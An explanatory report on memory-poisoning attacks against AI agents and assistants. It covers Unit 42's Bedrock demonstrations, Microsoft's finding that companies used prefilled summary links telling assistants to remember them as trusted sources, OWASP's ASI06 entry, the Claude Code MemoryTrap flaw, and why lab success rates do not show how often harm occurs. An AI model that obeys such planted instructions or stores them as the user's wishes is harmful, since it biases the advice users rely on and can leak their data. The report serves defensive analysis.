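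In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, a demonstration of behaviour that persists through an agent's memory. It used Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. Two of the company's researchers, Chen and Lu (2025), had presented related work, *Breaking AI Agents*, at a conference earlier that year. They worked out what an agent could do, exploited its tools, and then poisoned its memory so that it kept leaking data.

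A later finding by Unit 42 involved a different Amazon product, Bedrock AgentCore, and did not require deceiving a model. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, the team reported on 8 April 2026 that a starter toolkit gave every agent permission to read and alter the memory of all the others in the same account. Amazon's cloud division replied that nobody should use these automatically created permissions in production. The case makes it less far-fetched to assume, as some laboratory studies do, that an attacker has direct access to memory, at least if the attacker has already taken over one agent in a carelessly configured account.

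These are demonstrations by researchers and don't show that criminals used the same methods. Dash and colleagues list the Gemini and Bedrock cases and a Microsoft report as "real-world incidents", but only the Microsoft report describes attempts by outsiders on ordinary users.

### Companies that planted recommendations

Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that companies were trying to get other people's assistants to remember them. They used links, often behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking a link opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it.

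Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind among links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools that promise better visibility in AI answers had made the method easy to adopt.

These counts are easy to misread. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that refers to more than 50 companies, apparently confusing the number of requests with the number of companies. The Microsoft report calls the practice a growing trend, but it gives a total for only one period, which can't show growth.

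The counts also don't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory, or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of harm, such as an executive who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. The report is therefore good evidence that companies attempted memory poisoning on ordinary users, but it doesn't establish that anyone suffered a loss.

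The method also exposes a weakness in defences based on provenance. The request arrives in the box where the user normally types, so an assistant could easily label it as the user's own words. Storing only the user's messages worked well against poisoned emails in the tests by Das and colleagues, but it might not stop this text. To stop it, the software would have to label text from a link separately from text the user typed.

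Microsoft says it has added protections to its assistant Copilot, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The protections include filters for known attack patterns, separation of outside content from the user's instructions, and a page where users can view and delete memories. The company doesn't give attack success rates before and after these changes. It also offers its security customers keyword searches for suspicious links, which should catch the crude requests it observed but could miss reworded ones.

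### Memory poisoning on OWASP's list

In December 2025, before the Microsoft report appeared, OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, published a list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The list includes memory and context poisoning as ASI06.

OWASP's ASI06 entry covers more than the memory poisoning that attack studies usually measure. According to the summary in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, it includes false material in document stores and in the current context as well as in long-term memory. A count of ASI06 incidents would therefore include some attacks that end with the session.

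OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post by a co-leader of the entry, describes the central concern as agents carrying untrusted input forward instead of just processing it once. Its example is MemoryTrap, a vulnerability in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code through which a routine developer task could lead to a lasting prompt injection. Researchers at Cisco found the vulnerability, and it too is not known to have been used in an attack on users.

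*OWASP ASI06*, a page by PointGuard AI, which sells protection for agents, recommends checking content before storage, separating different users' memories, scoring provenance, giving unverified entries less weight as they age, and having people review risky retrievals. Experimental support for these measures is mixed, and giving older entries less weight can favour new false records over old true ones.

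The list helps organisations decide which risks to examine, but it reflects expert judgement and doesn't measure how often memory poisoning happens.

### Why success rates don't give the frequency of harm

A test starts with an attack already under way and measures how often it works. The number of people affected also depends on how many encounter it:

successful attacks = encounters × end-to-end success rate

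The number of times an attack succeeds in a deployed product depends on how many users encounter it, as well as on the success rate measured in the laboratory. If an assistant has a million users and an attack works 60 per cent of the time, it would succeed six times a month if one user in 100,000 encountered it each month, and 6,000 times if one in 100 did.

The success rate may also differ outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's email has already passed the spam filter, and they always follow it with a question that suits the false memory. Their trained attack is also far stronger than simpler ones. Five simple attacks stored nothing on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but one of them passed all three tests in 78.6 per cent of scheduled runs on Grok 4.1 Fast. The real rate depends on which attacks are in circulation, which models people use and how many emails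 an attacker sends.

A successful attack can do anything from slightly biasing a shopping tip to stealing every later conversation. These tests don't collect data on the average harm per success, so their success counts alone aren't enough to estimate total harm.

Harm could be common even if few victims report it, because a victim who gets a poor recommendation may never connect it with a link she clicked weeks earlier. If one victim in 100 noticed the false memory and reported it, the 6,000 monthly successes in the example would produce 60 reports, and the six successes would usually produce none.

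Vendors could reduce the uncertainty by using data they may already have to count how many memories their assistants saved from pre-filled links, how many of those the assistants later retrieved, and how many users deleted them. Microsoft runs both an email-security service and an assistant with memory, but it reported only the number of attempts.
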